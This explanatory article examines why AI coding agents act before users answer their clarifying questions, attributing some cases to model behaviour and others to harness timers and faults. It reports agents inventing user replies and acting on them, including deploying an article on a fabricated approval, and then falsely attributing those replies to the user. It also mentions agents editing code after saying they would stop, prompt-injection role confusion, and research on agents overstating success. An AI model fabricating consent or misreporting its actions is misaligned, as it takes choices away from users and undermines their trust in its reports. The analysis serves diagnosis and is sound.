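# AI agents that answer their own clarifying questions before the user replies

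## What happens between a question and its answer

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. Agents that write software sometimes ask the user to choose between options, then choose for themselves and carry on before the user replies. A question the agent handles this way is called a self-answered question. This behaviour has several causes, some in the model and some in the software around it, and they look much alike to the user.

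In *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, a blog post of 9 July 2026, a developer describes a typical case. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked the developer which of a few approaches to take. The developer thought for what felt like a few seconds, then looked back and found that the agent had picked an approach and started work. It happened again a few minutes later, and after the third time the developer looked for the cause. Claude Code had a timer that made it continue after 60 seconds without an answer, a default that Anthropic has since dropped.

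The software ended the wait, although the post describes an agent that "answered its own question", and most users would put it that way. Telling such cases apart requires knowing a little about how an agent works.

### The model, the harness and the turn

A language model takes in text and produces text. It relies on other software, which engineers call the harness, to open files, run programs and detect whether anyone is at the keyboard. One harness is Claude Code, which Anthropic describes as the layer that provides the tools and manages the model's input. To read a file, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and its inputs. The harness carries out the request and returns the output as text.

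*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call. If it calls a tool, the harness runs the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls. The cycle ends when the model produces a message and no further calls, and control returns to the user.

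A turn is everything from the user's request to the agent's closing message. Anthropic's developer documentation instead counts each pass through the loop as a turn, so a small bug fix that is one turn in Codex is four there. The longer unit is more useful for discussing questions, because the harness returns control to the user at the end of it.

The model learns about the user only through the prompt. Codex sends the whole conversation again with each request, as Bolin explains, and every entry in it carries a role label, such as "user" or "assistant". The "user" label does not guarantee that a person wrote the message. Before the person's first request, Codex inserts its own messages under that label, including one that gives the working directory. Similarly, in the examples in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a tool's output goes back to the model inside a "user" message, with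 an identifier that ties it to the call. That identifier separates the tool's output from text that a person typed, except with a question tool, where the person's answer is itself the tool's output. The model therefore receives whatever the harness puts there as the answer.

### Three ways to stop for the user

An agent can ask a clarifying question in plain text. Bolin notes that the message ending a turn may be a follow-up question. The harness handles that question like any other text, and the agent waits for a reply only because the model has stopped requesting tools. But the model can ask a question and keep working, because a single response can contain both text and tool calls, according to Anthropic's account of the loop. If the model writes "Which would you prefer?" and calls the file editor in the same response, the harness runs the edit as it would any other, without waiting for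 the user's answer.

A question tool works differently. AskUserQuestion in Claude Code and request_user_input in Codex are tools that the model calls in order to show the user a question with options. Anthropic sets out the normal sequence in its guide to the Agent SDK, a kit for building Claude Code's loop into other applications:

1. The model calls AskUserQuestion with one to four questions, each with two to four options.
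2. The harness passes the call to a function that the application's programmer has written, and the run pauses.
3. The application shows the options and collects the user's choice, or the user's own words if the programmer allows free text.
4. The function returns an answers object, a small record that pairs the text of each question with the label of the chosen option.
5. The harness gives the record to the model as the result of its call, and the run resumes.

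The pause has no built-in time limit. If the user might take longer to reply than the program can reasonably stay running, the program can save the session, shut down and resume later. Waiting is up to the model when it asks in plain text, but up to the harness when it uses a question tool. The model cannot continue while the harness is paused, because nothing is querying it.

Some question tools are designed not to pause the agent. *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.3 & alpha.4* (2026) describes a test version of Codex with a second tool, request_user_input_async, which immediately returns "accepted" and lets the turn continue. The user's answer arrives in a later turn. Meanwhile, the agent is meant to work on whatever does not depend on the answer, and the write-up advises against using the tool for decisions that the entire next step depends on. An agent using this tool answers its own question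 only if it acts on the choice it left open before the user replies.

Permission prompts look similar to clarifying questions, but the harness uses them to ask the user to allow or refuse a particular action, such as deleting a file. The harness shows the prompt after the model requests the action and before running it, so the model doesn't have to ask anything. The two kinds of dialog can share a channel, as in the Agent SDK, where one function receives both. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, approvals for commands and file changes have their own message types, but approval for an action in a connected app may go out through the question tool, with "Accept", "Decline" and "Cancel" as the options.

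The look of a dialog is a poor guide to what the user's answer controls. If the user refuses permission, the harness blocks the action and sends the model a rejection message. When the user answers a clarifying question, the harness only passes the answer to the model as text and does not make the model follow it.

### Where a false answer can come from

Take an invented example. A developer asks an agent to add a login to a small web shop. One option is session cookies, where the server keeps a record of who has logged in. The other is a JWT (JSON Web Token), a signed pass that the browser carries and the server can check without such a record. Both are respectable choices, and changing from one to the other later means rewriting much of the login code. A normal run goes like this:

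1. The harness sends the model the request, the standing instructions and the list of tools.
2. The model calls a tool to read the server's code, and the harness returns the files.
3. The model asks: "JWT or session cookies?"
4. The harness shows the two options and pauses.
5. The developer picks session cookies, and the harness returns that label to the model.
6. The model writes the login code with session cookies and closes the turn with a summary.

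Something other than the developer can supply the answer at four points in this run.

The standing instructions can settle whether the model waits for an answer at step 1, before it reads any code. If they tell the model to make reasonable assumptions and keep going, it may still print the question, but only as a formality. For example, a February 2026 change to Codex, preserved in the code repository *Agent IDE*, told the model that the question tool was unavailable in Default mode and added guidance to prioritize execution and work from assumptions. Users can write such instructions too. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) gives a sample for automated runs that tells the model not to use the question tool, to take the most conservative interpretation, and to mark the decision with a TODO comment, which at least lets the developer find it later.

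At step 3 the model can ask a question and continue without an answer. If it asks in plain text, it can do this by making a tool call after the question. It can also continue after using a question tool if nobody has built the pause. Vercel's *Structured Questions*, a programming lesson, has the reader write a tool that prints the question and immediately returns the question, the options and the line "(Awaiting user response.)". The lesson first says that the model "sits and waits", but later says that the model continues and that a real harness would pause. The second description fits the code. The tool has returned, so the loop queries the model again, and the agent stops only if the model responds to that line by ending its turn. If the model writes the JWT code instead, that is its own choice, because the tool result correctly showed that the user had not answered.

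The model can also write the developer's reply itself. Language models continue text, and in a conversation an answer usually follows a question. Suppose the model writes "The user prefers session cookies" after its own question. The harness adds this sentence to the prompt for later queries, as it does with all the model's output. The sentence still carries the "assistant" label, but if the model loses track of who wrote it, it will build on a preference that the developer never expressed.

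The last point is step 5, where the harness can return text that did not come from the developer. Anthropic's interface rejects a follow-up request in which a tool call lacks its result, so to continue the run without an answer, the harness has to supply a result itself. It might send a notice that time ran out, an error message or a default option. Text returned in place of a user's answer is a synthetic result.

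A synthetic result can make clear that the choice is still open, for example by noting that the user may be away. But an application that fills in the first option whenever nobody is there returns a record identical to a real answer, because the answers object, as Anthropic describes it, pairs questions with labels and doesn't include who picked them. A model that then writes the JWT code is correctly following the answer it received, so retraining the model would not fix the fault.

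These causes can combine. The timer that affected the developer in July is still an option in Claude Code. According to Anthropic, the harness closes the question and reports that the user may be away, and the model then proceeds on its own judgment. Both are involved in a case like that, so it is too coarse to ask whether "the agent" answered its own question. The session record can show what each did if it includes everything that passed between the question and the first edit that depended on it. An edit straight after the question points to the model, and a tool result that the developer never gave points to the harness.

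### What asking changes

Two other behaviours are easy to confuse with this one. An agent can guess without asking, in which case the developer may never learn that there was a choice. Or it can ask, get an answer and go against it. If the agent asks whether to delete the old table of users, the developer says no, and the agent deletes it anyway, it has overridden the developer's answer rather than invented one. A permission prompt offers some protection here, since the harness will not run a call that the user refused, but it covers only that call. Anthropic notes that after a refusal the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed, and a different approach may have the same effect as the refused call.

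It is odd for an agent to answer its own clarifying question, because asking signals that the choice belongs to the user. An agent that guesses silently can be defended as having taken the matter for a detail the developer would not care about, but that defence no longer holds once it has asked. Anthropic's guide describes clarifying questions as a means for tasks with several valid approaches, so that the agent's decisions match what the user prefers "rather than guessing". An agent that goes on without a reply makes the guess that its question was meant to avoid.

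Answering its own question can be worse for the developer than guessing silently. A developer who has just read the agent's question will reasonably assume that work has stopped, and may think it over or take a break while the agent builds the login. But the developer does know there was a choice, and can check which option the agent chose.

A model's question may be weak evidence that it needs the answer, though. In Vercel's lesson, the agent's standing instructions set the order of events (search, then ask, then act) and give "add auth" as an example of a request that calls for a question. An agent following such instructions may ask about JWTs because they call for a question at that point, whether or not anything in the code made the developer's preference matter. The developer sees only the question and has good reason to assume the agent needs the answer.

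## When the model itself supplies the answer

A model can proceed without the developer's answer in two ways. It can ask its question and start work in the same turn, with no reply in the record, or it can write a reply as if it were the developer and then follow it.

### Asking and acting in one turn

A harness continues or stops depending on how the model's response ends. Anthropic's interface gives every response a stop reason, such as "end_turn" when the model finished naturally or "tool_use" when the response calls a tool. If a response contains both the question "JWT or session cookies?" and a call to the file editor, its stop reason is "tool_use", so the harness carries on without waiting for an answer.

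Harnesses can't treat every message to the user as the end of a turn, because agents often write to the user in the middle of a task. OpenAI's format guide for its gpt-oss models, quoted in *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, allows for a "preamble", a message that tells the user which tools the model is about to call. The format has a marker that ends a message without ending the turn. Few developers would want the agent to stop after a useful preamble such as "I'll check the config files first", but the harness can't distinguish it from a question in the same position.

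*Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, describes this problem in Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent. The user reports that the agent, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, proposed a code change, asked "Shall I proceed?" and immediately edited the file, even though its visible reasoning contained the words "Awaiting User Confirmation".

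The user thought that phrase referred to a state of the editor and asked Google to make sure that it ends the turn. But the phrase came from the model's reasoning, and a harness acts on tool calls regardless of what the reasoning contains about waiting. "Shall I proceed?" was also ordinary text rather than a permission prompt, so no dialog stopped the model from making the edit, even though it had correctly described waiting as its next step.

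When the user complained, the agent called this a "Single Turn" error. It said it had written an explanation, then a proposal, and then added the edit to the end of the same message when it should have stopped. It also said the system runs tool calls as soon as the model generates them.

That account may well have the order of events right, and Antigravity's log of step 1693, where the user places the failure, would show whether it does. If one response contained both the question and the edit, the model itself continued without waiting for a reply. If the log had two responses with no reply between them, the harness must have queried the model again on its own, and the failure would be partly Antigravity's fault. But even if the order is right, the account doesn't explain why the model continued, because the agent only calls it a mistake.

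The agent's explanation of the cause is unreliable. It writes that explanation in the same way as any other text, which is why Leth (2026), in *The model will tell you it worked when it didn’t*, calls an agent's report on its own work "a plausible account of what probably happened, assembled afterwards". The model may also have lost its earlier reasoning. In *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a LessWrong discussion, one contributor cites documentation from several AI developers to show that models commonly lose their reasoning from earlier turns once the user sends a new message. OpenAI's documentation describes discarding it. Anthropic removed it on older models but keeps it by default from Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards. If Antigravity discards it, Gemini was explaining the edit from the transcript alone. The user was also alarmed, and an alarmed message can prompt an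 apologetic reply.

The closest measurement is of a related behaviour, in which an agent says there is nothing left to do and edits the code anyway. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated developer ask Codex and Claude Code, ten times in a row, to refactor programs that were already clean, that is, to tidy the code without changing what it does. The developer never named a target or a reason. The study covered five models and 60 codebases, for a total of 3,000 turns.

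On short algorithm programs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited the code in 36% of the turns where it had indicated that it should stop. The figure was 24.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, 16% for GPT-5.4, and 4% for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. On larger student programs, Opus 4.8 reached 71.7%.

Some of those turns may contain real self-answered questions, because Jiang and colleagues' keyword detector flags requests for a concrete goal, such as "If you have a concrete goal, share it," as well as refusals and claims that the code is already good. They report a single rate for all three.

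The detector is imprecise, however. It caught 430 of the 454 turns in which the agent changed nothing, but its precision was 0.72, which implies that it also found stopping language in about 167 turns in which the agent did edit. The precision figure counts those turns as detector errors, while the rates above count them as contradictions by the model, and keyword matching can't distinguish the two. The simulated developer had also just asked for an edit, so an agent that made one was following a request, whereas Gemini's user had not yet agreed to anything. The 71.7% therefore doesn't measure how often Opus 4.8 answers its own questions. It does make the Antigravity post easier to believe, because it suggests that what a model says about stopping is a poor guide to its next tool call.

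### Writing the user's reply

An agent that invents a reply has lost track of who is speaking. Before a conversation reaches the model, a template turns the role labels that identify each speaker into special markers, such as those that open and close a user's message. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a study of how role labels affect models, lists the markers of several model families and finds that they differ substantially. In every family, the model receives the conversation as one stream of text, and the markers are the only formal boundary between the developer's words and the model's own.

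A language model can write either side of a conversation. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) recounts that an early model given "What is 1+1?" might continue with "What is 2+2?" Developers now train models to write the assistant's part, and the standard method does not train them to produce the user's words. Models can still write the user's part after this training. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) uses this ability by placing the marker for a user's message after a chat model's reply and having the same model write what comes next. A model that has asked "JWT or session cookies?" can also write the user's answer, "Session cookies, please."

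Normally the model can't answer its own question, because the software stops generating text when the model ends its turn and waits for the real user. But the model can write the user's reply inside its own message, without any marker. It can also write the reply if the harness queries it again when the user's reply is expected.

Gareth Dwyer, a developer who uses several coding agents, came across two invented messages in late January 2026. *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (2026) describes one of them. Dwyer asked Claude Code to preview an article and list its five worst errors. Claude found five bad typos, then invented a reply from him: "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the article with the typos. Dwyer had switched off permission prompts, so Claude could publish without his approval. When he asked about the message, Claude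 falsely replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

Dwyer's other case fits the definition of a self-answered question more closely, because Claude had asked something. After failing to finish a search for cheap flights, Claude asked whether to run it again for the missing routes. It then answered "That's enough, thanks!" and added, in Dwyer's voice, that he would check the other routes by hand, though Dwyer had made no such plan. An agent that ignores its own question leaves the user's wishes unstated, but Claude made up Dwyer's, and anyone reading the transcript later could mistake the invented reply for his decision.

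Models can also invent user messages when nobody has asked a question. Young, who started the LessWrong discussion, had Claude Code running in a loop to check on training runs at intervals. Between checks, Claude sent itself messages that began with "Human:" and acted on them, including instructions to change how it monitored the runs. Young saw this with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

In several reports, the model answers its own question after an automated message arrives from the harness. One commenter in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* posted an excerpt in which Claude asks whether to commit its work (record it in the project's history). The harness then sends a notice that a background agent has finished. Claude then writes "Yes, please commit" itself, followed by an instruction to change one of the project's default settings. The commenter interrupted before Claude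 had changed anything.

Dwyer (2026) added an almost identical experience, from the Hacker News user nathell, to *Claude mixes up who said what*. Claude was translating a program from one programming language to another and asked, "Shall I commit this progress?" After several background commands finished, Claude wrote, in nathell's name, "Yes, go ahead and commit!"

The notice of a finished task probably matters because it makes the harness query the model again when the last message to the user is an open question. If the notice also arrives under the "user" label, the model is probably even more likely to predict an answer there. nathell's explanation is that Claude Code treated the notices as user input, so Claude concluded that its question had gone unanswered and answered it.

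According to a release note for Claude Code, Anthropic has since changed the notices to state explicitly that no human input has occurred, to keep Claude from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". This is the best evidence that the problem is real, since a company would be unlikely to write such a fix over a few misread screenshots. The fix depends on both the harness, which supplies the warning, and the model, which has to heed it.

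### Whether the harness or the model mislabels the speaker

In April 2026 Dwyer blamed the harness, arguing that Claude Code was labelling some of Claude's internal reasoning as messages from the user, which would explain why Claude insisted that he had sent them. After his article reached the top of Hacker News, readers objected that people had seen similar mix-ups in other interfaces and with other models, including on ChatGPT's website. Dwyer added the objection to the article, along with an observation that the mix-ups seem to happen when a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in.

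One argument for blaming the harness is that it puts so much under the "user" label. An April 2026 analysis of one set of Claude Code logs, *role='user' is mostly not human-typed*, found that 86.7% of the 17,305 entries with that label did not plausibly come from a person. Nearly all of these were tool results, which carry an identifier, so the percentage overstates how confusing they are. But 632 entries contained reminders inserted by the harness. Codex logs tool results separately from user messages.

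Harnesses have also made the mistake that Dwyer suspected, though with other kinds of text. Anthropic fixed a fault in which Claude Code treated the output of scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic messages from other programs) as keyboard input. In auto mode, where Claude Code works with fewer permission prompts, such a message could approve a pending action. In *Raw xml pre-filled message after /loop*, staff at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, confirm that an internal notice appeared in a user's input box, although it was not sent from there.

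A fault in the harness can also look like a fault in the model. Anthropic's engineers traced one set of complaints about forgetfulness and odd tool choices to a bug that kept dropping Claude's earlier reasoning, so Claude continued working "increasingly without memory of why". Human and automated code reviews had missed the bug.

But Dwyer's specific theory fits the invented messages badly. "That's enough, thanks!" reads like a user ending the conversation, not a model working through a problem. In the LessWrong excerpt, "Yes, please commit" also follows the same bullet as Claude's other lines, while the commenter's own words follow a different symbol, so Claude Code was evidently displaying the approval as Claude's output. When the commenter objected, Claude replied that the message had "appeared as if it came from you". If the harness sent the line to the model under the label it displayed,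 the model mistook its own text for the user's.

One commenter on Dwyer's article argued that research had already described the phenomenon, citing the paper by Ye and colleagues. The paper partly supports this claim. It is mainly about attacks in which a stranger hides instructions in a web page, but it also tests how models judge who is speaking.

To do this, the authors built what they call role probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state at each word and estimates which role the model assigns to that word. If they had trained it on real conversations, it could have learned to recognise the style of users rather than the effect of the label. So they took ordinary web text, wrapped identical passages in each of five role labels, and trained the probe to recover the label. The probability that it gives to "user" is the word's "Userness":

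Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)

Here h_t is the model's internal state at word t (strictly, at a token, which may be part of a word).

They then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output. Across four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, text that sounded like a user still registered as a user's, with Userness between 76% and 88%. It should have fallen close to zero if the label determined how the models classified the text.

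Stating that text comes from the user has a similar effect. Ye and colleagues placed the same instruction in 212 templates, 24% of which declared that the text came from the user. Every template in the top 5% for Userness was one of these. Claude makes the same kind of declaration when it begins a message with "Human:".

This largely explains why a model would obey "Please deploy" once the words are in the conversation, even under the wrong label. The paper does not study why the model wrote them. Its relabelling test also used tool labels, whereas Claude's invented replies presumably carried the "assistant" label, and none of the four models was Claude. Labels can still matter, however. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, changing only the role label around the false statement "5 × 16 = 96" affected whether models flagged the error.

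The observation about long conversations has some indirect support. Ye and colleagues found that the later text appears, the less strongly a model registers it as a system instruction, even inside the proper markers. That makes it plausible that models get worse at telling speakers apart as a conversation grows, but the finding concerns system instructions, not the distinction between user and assistant.

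The most informative case comes from Cursor, because the company could inspect its own side of the exchange. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, a user of Claude Opus 4.7 describes an agent that offered options A, B and C on 27 May 2026. The message "I choose B" then appeared in Chinese, with a date, a time and the tag Cursor puts around a user's words. The user had not sent it, but the agent took it as the user's choice and carried on.

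Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. The editor was telling the model that its previous response had been interrupted and that it should continue, even when the reply was complete and the model should have waited for the user. The model was also copying labels such as "Human:" from its prompt into its output and writing the user's side of the conversation. The editor failed to treat these labels as plain text, so the invented messages could look real. The two bugs reinforced each other in a loop that used up some of the user's paid quota. The staff later reported that the false continuations should be much less common in current versions, but they were still tracking the invented "Human:" messages.

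Outsiders usually can't settle such a case, because what an agent shows on screen need not match what the harness sends to the model. Someone with the raw logs could settle it by looking for the invented line in two places, the model's output and the harness's next request:

| Is the line in the model's output? | Label in the next request | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Assistant | The model wrote the line and then misread it |
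| Yes | User | The model wrote the line and the harness mislabelled it |
| No | User | The harness inserted the line |

The logs would also show whether the model had produced a genuine marker for a user's message. If it had, the software running the model should have stopped it there.

To measure how much the harness contributed by restarting the model at a bad moment, a developer could replay a conversation like nathell's many times from the point where the background commands finish. Some replays would deliver the notice under the "user" label and others under the "system" label, and the developer would count the invented approvals in each group. Anthropic made this comparison easier on 28 May 2026 by letting harnesses send system messages in the middle of a conversation, starting with Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*, the model then treats the text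 as a system instruction rather than as user text. Claude Code still doesn't use the feature for everything. According to Anthropic's changelog, text that certain add-ons attach to a prompt has stayed in the user's turn since 4 November 2026.

### Why the reports don't give a rate

A few good transcripts are enough to show that agents act on replies nobody gave. They can't show how often this happens, because people post the failures and not the sessions in which the agent asked and waited. Dwyer saw his cases within a single day and then none for months. He suspects that people notice only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad. If so, harmless inventions are missing from the record, along with any others that users didn't spot. His April article includes a more memorable case from Reddit, in which Claude told itself to "Tear down the H100 too" (an H100 is an expensive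 Nvidia processor) and then attributed the order to the user.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) illustrates the work needed to measure how often agents misbehave. Zhang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions for two other kinds of misconduct: overstating success, and weakening the review of the agent's work without permission. They wrote a detailed definition of each with worked examples, had a language model apply it to every session, and refined it to avoid false alarms in severe cases. They found severe weakening of review in 1.9% of the sessions from a public collection and in 0.0% of those from Transluce's own work. Even a careful count of self-answered questions in one group of users might therefore be of little use for estimating the rate in another.

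Same-turn action would be easier to count than invented replies. A program could find every response that contains both a question to the user and a tool call, but a reader or a tested model would still have to judge whether the action depended on the answer. An agent that asks about session cookies and fixes a spelling mistake in the same turn has done nothing wrong. To count invented replies, the researcher needs to know what the user really typed, and the "user" label doesn't reliably show this. In the Claude Code logs, only 13.3% of the entries with that label were left as possible human messages after the analyst's filtering.

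## When the software answers for the user

Some harnesses also end the wait themselves, either by design, with a timer, or by accident, when a fault closes a question the user is still reading. The model then receives a synthetic result, and only the wording of that result can indicate that nobody answered.

### Claude Code's 60-second timer

Anthropic released version 2.1.198 of Claude Code on 1 July 2026. Until then, the AskUserQuestion tool had made Claude wait until the user answered. In the new version, the harness closed the question after 60 seconds without a response, and Claude continued without an answer.

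The fullest account comes from Olaf Alders, a developer who compared the program's code across versions and published the results on 17 July. nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* ("away from keyboard"), an opinion piece for people who build software without programming, summarises his findings and ends by recommending platforms for them. Its title is misleading, because the timer answered questions and never approved actions. But other evidence supports the main facts. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026), an independent comparison of that release with the previous one, lists new settings for an AFK timeout and countdown, and the Anthropic engineer responsible later confirmed the change.

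Users could easily miss the timer. Claude Code showed the countdown only for the last 20 seconds, and for the first 40 the dialog looked like one that would wait. Someone running several agents in separate windows might never see the countdown. Because the timer measured idle time, it also kept running while a user read or thought without touching the keyboard. The developer who wrote the July blog post had been at the screen the whole time, weighing the options.

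### What Claude received when time ran out

The harness returned a message as the result of the question tool. The message accurately reported how long the question had gone without a response and that the user might be away, then gave an instruction: "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far." Claude was following that instruction when it continued.

Sources disagree about whether a timeout could also choose an option. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, wrote that Claude Code adopts whichever option is pre-selected in the dialog. If it did so even when nobody had touched the question, it might treat JWT as the choice of the developer adding a login to a web shop, because JWT was first in the list.

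Anthropic's settings reference describes something narrower. A timeout submits "whatever options you had already selected", which means choices the user has made but not yet sent, rather than an option that the dialog highlights by default. Together with the message that Alders found, this gives two cases:

- If the user has selected nothing, the harness reports that there was no response and Claude makes the choice.
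- If the user has selected something, the harness submits that selection and Claude decides whatever is left.

Tsukuboshi's description fits only the second case, which may be the worse one for the user. Suppose Claude asks in one dialog whether to use JWTs or session cookies and whether a login should last a day or a month. The developer tentatively selects session cookies and goes to ask a colleague about the second question. A minute later the timer runs out, the harness submits the half-finished form, and Claude guesses the login length. The colleague's advice might also have changed the developer's first answer, but the harness has already submitted it as final.

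### Why the exemption for permission prompts did not reassure everyone

The timer did not apply to permission prompts or to the plan-approval dialog. Claude could choose JWT without the user's answer, but users who kept permission prompts on still had to approve a restricted command before Claude could run it.

Many users, however, turn permission prompts off or approve certain commands in advance so the agent can work uninterrupted. For them, nocode.tech argues, the agent's question was "the only gate left". In its example, an agent asks whether to install a new version on the staging system, used for testing, or the production system, used by customers. If the user has already approved the installation command and doesn't answer before the timeout, Claude can pick production and install the new version there. The article cites no actual case of this happening.

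The model can ignore the answer to a clarifying question, but the harness does make it pause until the question is answered. While the question is open, the agent can't install anything, and a user who sees a worrying question has time to stop the run. The timer removed that pause, so nocode.tech's argument holds.

### An unannounced change and its reversal

Anthropic listed 30 changes in its changelog for version 2.1.198 and 24 for version 2.1.199, but mentioned the timer in neither. This was unusual, since Alders counted 15 earlier entries about AskUserQuestion across 13 versions. According to Tech Dev Notes, Anthropic did update the Agent SDK's type definitions to describe questions that the timer had resolved, but few ordinary users would ever open that file, which specifies what data programmers can exchange with Claude Code.

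On 2 July a user, Aleksey Nogin, reported the behaviour on GitHub as issue 73125. Within an hour, someone replied with a workaround that used CLAUDE_AFK_TIMEOUT_MS, an environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it starts). Anthropic had not documented the variable, and Claude Code's settings menu had no option for the timer. The issue drew 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments.

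About two days after the report, Anthropic reversed the default in version 2.1.200, writing in the release note that questions would "no longer auto-continue by default". Users can now set a timer of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes, but the default is "never". The blog post about three self-answered questions in one day is dated 9 July, several days after the reversal. Its author was probably still running one of the two earlier versions, because the post recommends a setting that only works from 2.1.200 onwards.

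Alders was not satisfied, because Anthropic had changed a default and left the timer in the program, "one config value away" from coming back. That is true of any optional feature, and some users did want this one. The stronger complaint is that Anthropic switched the timer on without telling anyone, even in the changelog, and could do so again.

In July, the environment variables still overrode the setting, according to nocode.tech, so someone who had used the workaround to lengthen the timer to an hour would still have had a one-hour timer after choosing "never". Anthropic explains that Claude Code reads the setting only from the user's own settings or from those that an organisation's administrators control. A downloaded project therefore can't use its settings files to start a timer on the user's machine.

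### Anthropic's reasons and the users' objections

Thariq Shihipar, the Anthropic engineer who made AskUserQuestion, took responsibility for the timer on Hacker News and apologised. He said that people use Claude Code differently as models improve, and that many had told him the question tool was unexpectedly blocking long jobs. Feedback inside Anthropic had been good. He said the timer should have been optional from the start and listed in the changelog. He added that he had not really intended the tool as a "safety gate", though it had become one for some users.

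Some of the people who replied recognised the problem. One had left Claude to finish a project that should have taken hours, and returned to find that it had asked a question early on and done nothing since.

Others did rely on the pause. One commenter called the question tool a last safeguard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. A question gives the user a chance to notice that the agent has started doing something odd. The commenter also thought people outside Anthropic were probably less well equipped than its staff for long unsupervised runs. That could explain why the internal feedback was misleading. Engineers who routinely leave agents running would notice the time saved, and they may have had other safeguards when an agent guessed wrong.

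Many of the replies were about Anthropic's procedures rather than the timer. Commenters asked why one engineer could change how everyone's agent behaved, whether a second person had reviewed the change, and why nobody more senior was explaining it. One suggested offering a slower "stable" version alongside a test version, as Google does with Chrome, so that users could choose how much risk to take. Another objected to a statement that some features might not appear in the changelog. If users can't rely on the changelog, they have no easy way to find out how long an agent will wait for them.

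The two groups wanted different defaults because they imagined different users. An agent that waits for an answer wastes the evening if the user has left, while a timer takes the decision away from a user who is still reading the question. The harness can't distinguish these cases from keyboard activity, but users can signal that they are leaving by turning on a timer or sending an ordinary message. One commenter reported good results with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable from announcing a dinner break and assigning two hours of work to do in the meantime.

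### Codex lets the model set the timer

In Codex, the model can set the time limit in milliseconds using autoResolutionMs, an optional field in its question tool, request_user_input. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026) summarises OpenAI's documentation of the field. "Todd Mercer" is a pen name for the developer-tools team at Aident, which sells connections between agents and other services.

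If the model includes the field, the application that shows the question may resolve it once the interval has passed. For the login example, the sequence would be:

1. The model calls request_user_input with the two options and sets autoResolutionMs to 60,000, or one minute.
2. The application shows the question with a countdown.
3. The developer doesn't answer in time.
4. The application resolves the question, and Codex continues from the result.

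In Codex, the model decides whether its question has a deadline, and the application decides whether to act on it. OpenAI's wording is "may", so an application could ignore the field and keep waiting. A Codex model that sets a deadline does so when it asks the question, allowing from the start that it might continue without an answer. In Claude Code, Claude gets no information about the timer until it runs out.

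The model may have little influence on the time limit, though. Users complain about a limit of 60 seconds, and a model would be unlikely to produce the same value each time without guidance. OpenAI may well recommend 60 seconds in the tool's description or in the model's standing instructions.

At the end of July 2026, users had no setting to turn the deadlines off. According to Mercer, a request for one was still open on OpenAI's issue tracker on 31 July. A commenter replying to Thariq wrote that OpenAI was "standing firm" against letting users disable its timeout, though an open request doesn't show that OpenAI has refused. The commenter added that some users had made their own versions of Codex with the missing option, which they could do because more of its code is public.

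Mercer's first remedy is a standing instruction that tells Codex to leave the field out and never treat silence as approval. Some users report that this works, but others still see a countdown. An instruction can only influence what the model writes in its tool call, and the model may include the field anyway.

The second remedy is a hook, a small script that Codex runs at a set point. Mercer's hook runs just before the question reaches the application, deletes any autoResolutionMs, and leaves the question and its options unchanged. This works whatever the model wrote, provided the hook runs. Codex skips the hook until the user has reviewed and trusted it, and OpenAI warns that some specialised tools can bypass hooks.

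Users can also disable the question tool, but then Codex can't show structured questions. It might ask in plain text, stop, or guess without asking. If it guesses, it still makes a choice without the user's approval, and now the user never sees that choice.

Mercer recommends a harmless test of whichever remedy the user adopts. The user tells Codex to ask which of two files to inspect, waits 75 seconds without answering, and checks that the question is still open and that Codex has done nothing. The user has to repeat the test after updates, because a new version of Codex may handle the field or the hook differently.

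### Cursor's false skips

Cursor also had a timer on its agent's questions. In a support forum thread titled *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user complained that the agent proceeded with defaults when a question timed out, and asked for a way to turn this off. The user was running version 3.7.40, a test build from 15 June 2026. Cursor's staff replied that they had removed the automatic skip.

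In *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, a user describes another fault, in which questions closed without an answer after anywhere from 44 seconds to three hours. Each time, the model received the text that Cursor sends when someone presses the Skip button, although the user had not pressed it.

At least once, this happened while the user was typing answers into the dialog. The agent received the skip and carried on. When the user finished and clicked Continue, the answers had no effect, apparently because the question had already been closed on Cursor's servers.

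The user tried to work out the cause by elimination. The computer hadn't gone to sleep, since some of the false skips came while the user was working on it. Cursor hadn't marked the whole application as inactive either, because that should have closed all the waiting questions together, and they closed hours apart. The delays also rule out a simple timer, because the longest was about 245 times the shortest.

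A dropped connection would account for all of this. The likely sequence, with the login question as an example, is as follows:

1. The model asks "JWT or session cookies?", and Cursor's server keeps the question open while the editor shows the dialog.
2. The connection that ties the question to the editor drops, perhaps for only a moment. The dialog stays on the screen, but the open question no longer has an owner, meaning a process that can deliver the developer's answer to it.
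3. The server closes the question with an empty result.
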